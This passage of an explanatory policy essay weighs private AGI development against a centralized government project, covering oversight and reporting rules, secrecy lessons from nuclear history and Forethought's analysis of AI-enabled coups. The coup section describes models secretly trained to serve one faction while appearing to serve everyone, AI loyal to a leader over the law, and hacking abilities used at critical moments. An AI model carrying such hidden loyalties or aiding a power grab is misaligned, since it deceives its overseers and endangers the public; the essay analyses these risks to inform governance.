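- thresholds at which work must stop, and emergency pauses that either technical staff or leaders can start;
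- a board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to reject new training runs;
- internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage;
- a division that follows foreign progress and prepares for crises such as theft of the weights;
- a research effort on verifying international agreements to limit AI;
- limits on how far AI systems may automate the project's own research.

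The reporting rules are the most detailed part. Teams would report on a regular schedule, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability on a set list. The companies' safety frameworks already had similar triggers in 2025. OpenAI's called for new tests when effective computing power, which also counts gains from better algorithms, doubled. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's was sixfold.

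For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies use to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. That is much faster than any company's disclosure in 2026, although the warning would go to a few officials, not the public.

She also wants the project to keep the option of abandoning the race if it can't build AGI safely. This may be the hardest feature to preserve. The United States began its atomic bomb project largely out of fear of a German bomb. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos for that reason, but almost all his colleagues stayed, and the project tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered. An AGI project with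 thousands of staff and a vast budget could just as easily continue after its original reason had gone.

### What outsiders can see

Much of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents came from outsiders. Hugging Face reported the attack on its own servers, the research groups METR and Redwood published investigations, and California's attorney general sued, all without needing a security clearance. Private companies still keep a great deal secret, which is one reason for the proposals to place permanent evaluators inside them. But information can still get out when employees change jobs, competitors test each other's products, or a court orders a company to hand over documents.

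A government project would probably be classified, and classification can hide dangers from the public for decades, as it did in the nuclear program. In December 1949, officials at the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, apparently to help develop ways of detecting Soviet plants. They didn't warn people living downwind, who learned of the release only in 1986, when the government published thousands of pages of documents.

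In 1979 a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a privately owned reactor in Pennsylvania, released fewer than 20 curies of the same kind of iodine. The owner played down the accident at first, but the news reported it within hours, and a presidential commission published its findings seven months later. These are only two cases, one a secret experiment and the other an accident at a power station, but they suggest that a licensed private operator may be easier to hold to account than the government that licenses it.

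The state's record on nuclear weapons looks better. No government has set off a nuclear explosion by accident in more than 80 years, but the United States came close in January 1961. A bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke apart over North Carolina, and one of the bombs went through most of the steps needed to explode. A government engineer later wrote that a single switch had prevented a catastrophe, and his report became public only in 2013.

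Secrecy would also hurt AI safety if the government classified its research on controlling AI, because researchers elsewhere couldn't check it for mistakes or use it on their own models. A good project might publish its safety methods and keep its training methods secret, but the two can be hard to separate.

### Who ends up with power

Aschenbrenner fears that a chief executive could use AI to seize power, but a head of government might do the same. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could fill the armed forces and government with AI systems that are openly loyal to them instead of to the law. Someone could secretly train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. Or a small group could keep the best models to itself and use them to plan, persuade or hack better than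 anyone who might resist.

| Route | Private companies under rules | A centralized project |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | A chief executive would need officials to put the company's models into government or the armed forces | The head of government could give the order directly |
| Secret loyalty | An executive, engineer or spy could build it in, but competitors have the skills to find it | Few outsiders would have both the skills and the access to find it |
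| Exclusive access | Competitors a few months behind limit the advantage, unless one company pulls far ahead | No American competitor, and no commercial reason to share the best model |

The centralized project looks more dangerous on all three. The difference would be smaller if a company automated its research and left its competitors behind, because its managers could then have nearly as much power with fewer constitutional limits. Forethought suggests that the government could prevent this without taking over the company, by requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power.

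Sharing powerful models creates risks too. *mythos and ai enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that hacking abilities like those of Mythos will spread to other companies and eventually to models that anyone can download. A small group could then disrupt important computer systems at a critical moment without controlling a leading developer. Spreading the technology gives more people a chance to attempt a coup from below, though concentrating it makes a coup from the top easier.

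A state project could have its own checks. Forethought imagines a project that only trains and tests models, while many companies adapt them and sell access. The law could strictly limit the project's powers to earn money, lobby or buy media companies. Forethought doubts that such limits would last once the project was very powerful, because its leaders could ignore them and still have no competitor. A monopoly could also change its policy on sharing models whenever it liked, whereas a company with competitors risks losing business if it hoards its best model.

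Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would probably be bad overall, mainly because of this concentration of power. It is very uncertain, and says it would change its mind if it turned out to be wrong that the government can secure several companies, that regulation can slow a domestic race, or that China would speed up in response. It also puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher could accept more risk of dictatorship in exchange for less racing.

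### When each arrangement looks safer

Private development looks safer when several companies have similar capabilities and a regulator can make them all pause. No one company has exclusive power, and each loses less by pausing. It also helps if companies can quickly confirm that a rival has paused, and if the government protects their model weights without choosing their research. In early December 2026 the leading American companies had similar capabilities, but no federal law could make them all pause, and none could verify that a rival had paused.

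A state project looks safer if those protections fail and one company is about to gain overwhelming power anyway, because a government that answers to voters and courts may be a better monopolist than a company. It also looks safer if spies can steal weights from every private developer but not from a single guarded site. Congress would need real power to stop the project, and the project's staff would need a safe way to report danger to people outside it. The benefit would also depend on whether China slowed down, or at least didn't speed up. If a president created the project by emergency order to win a race, with no independent board, it would have most of the disadvantages of both private development and state control.

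Some proposals fall between private development and state control. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies train the largest models jointly with companies, at a few heavily secured sites. That could reduce racing between companies, and no single president would control the result. *The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026) explores a collaboration between governments, though Forethought doesn't currently plan to take the work much further. Either arrangement would take a long time to negotiate, perhaps years. If AGI arrives as early as some forecasters expect, the practical choice will be between existing companies and a hastily assembled government project.
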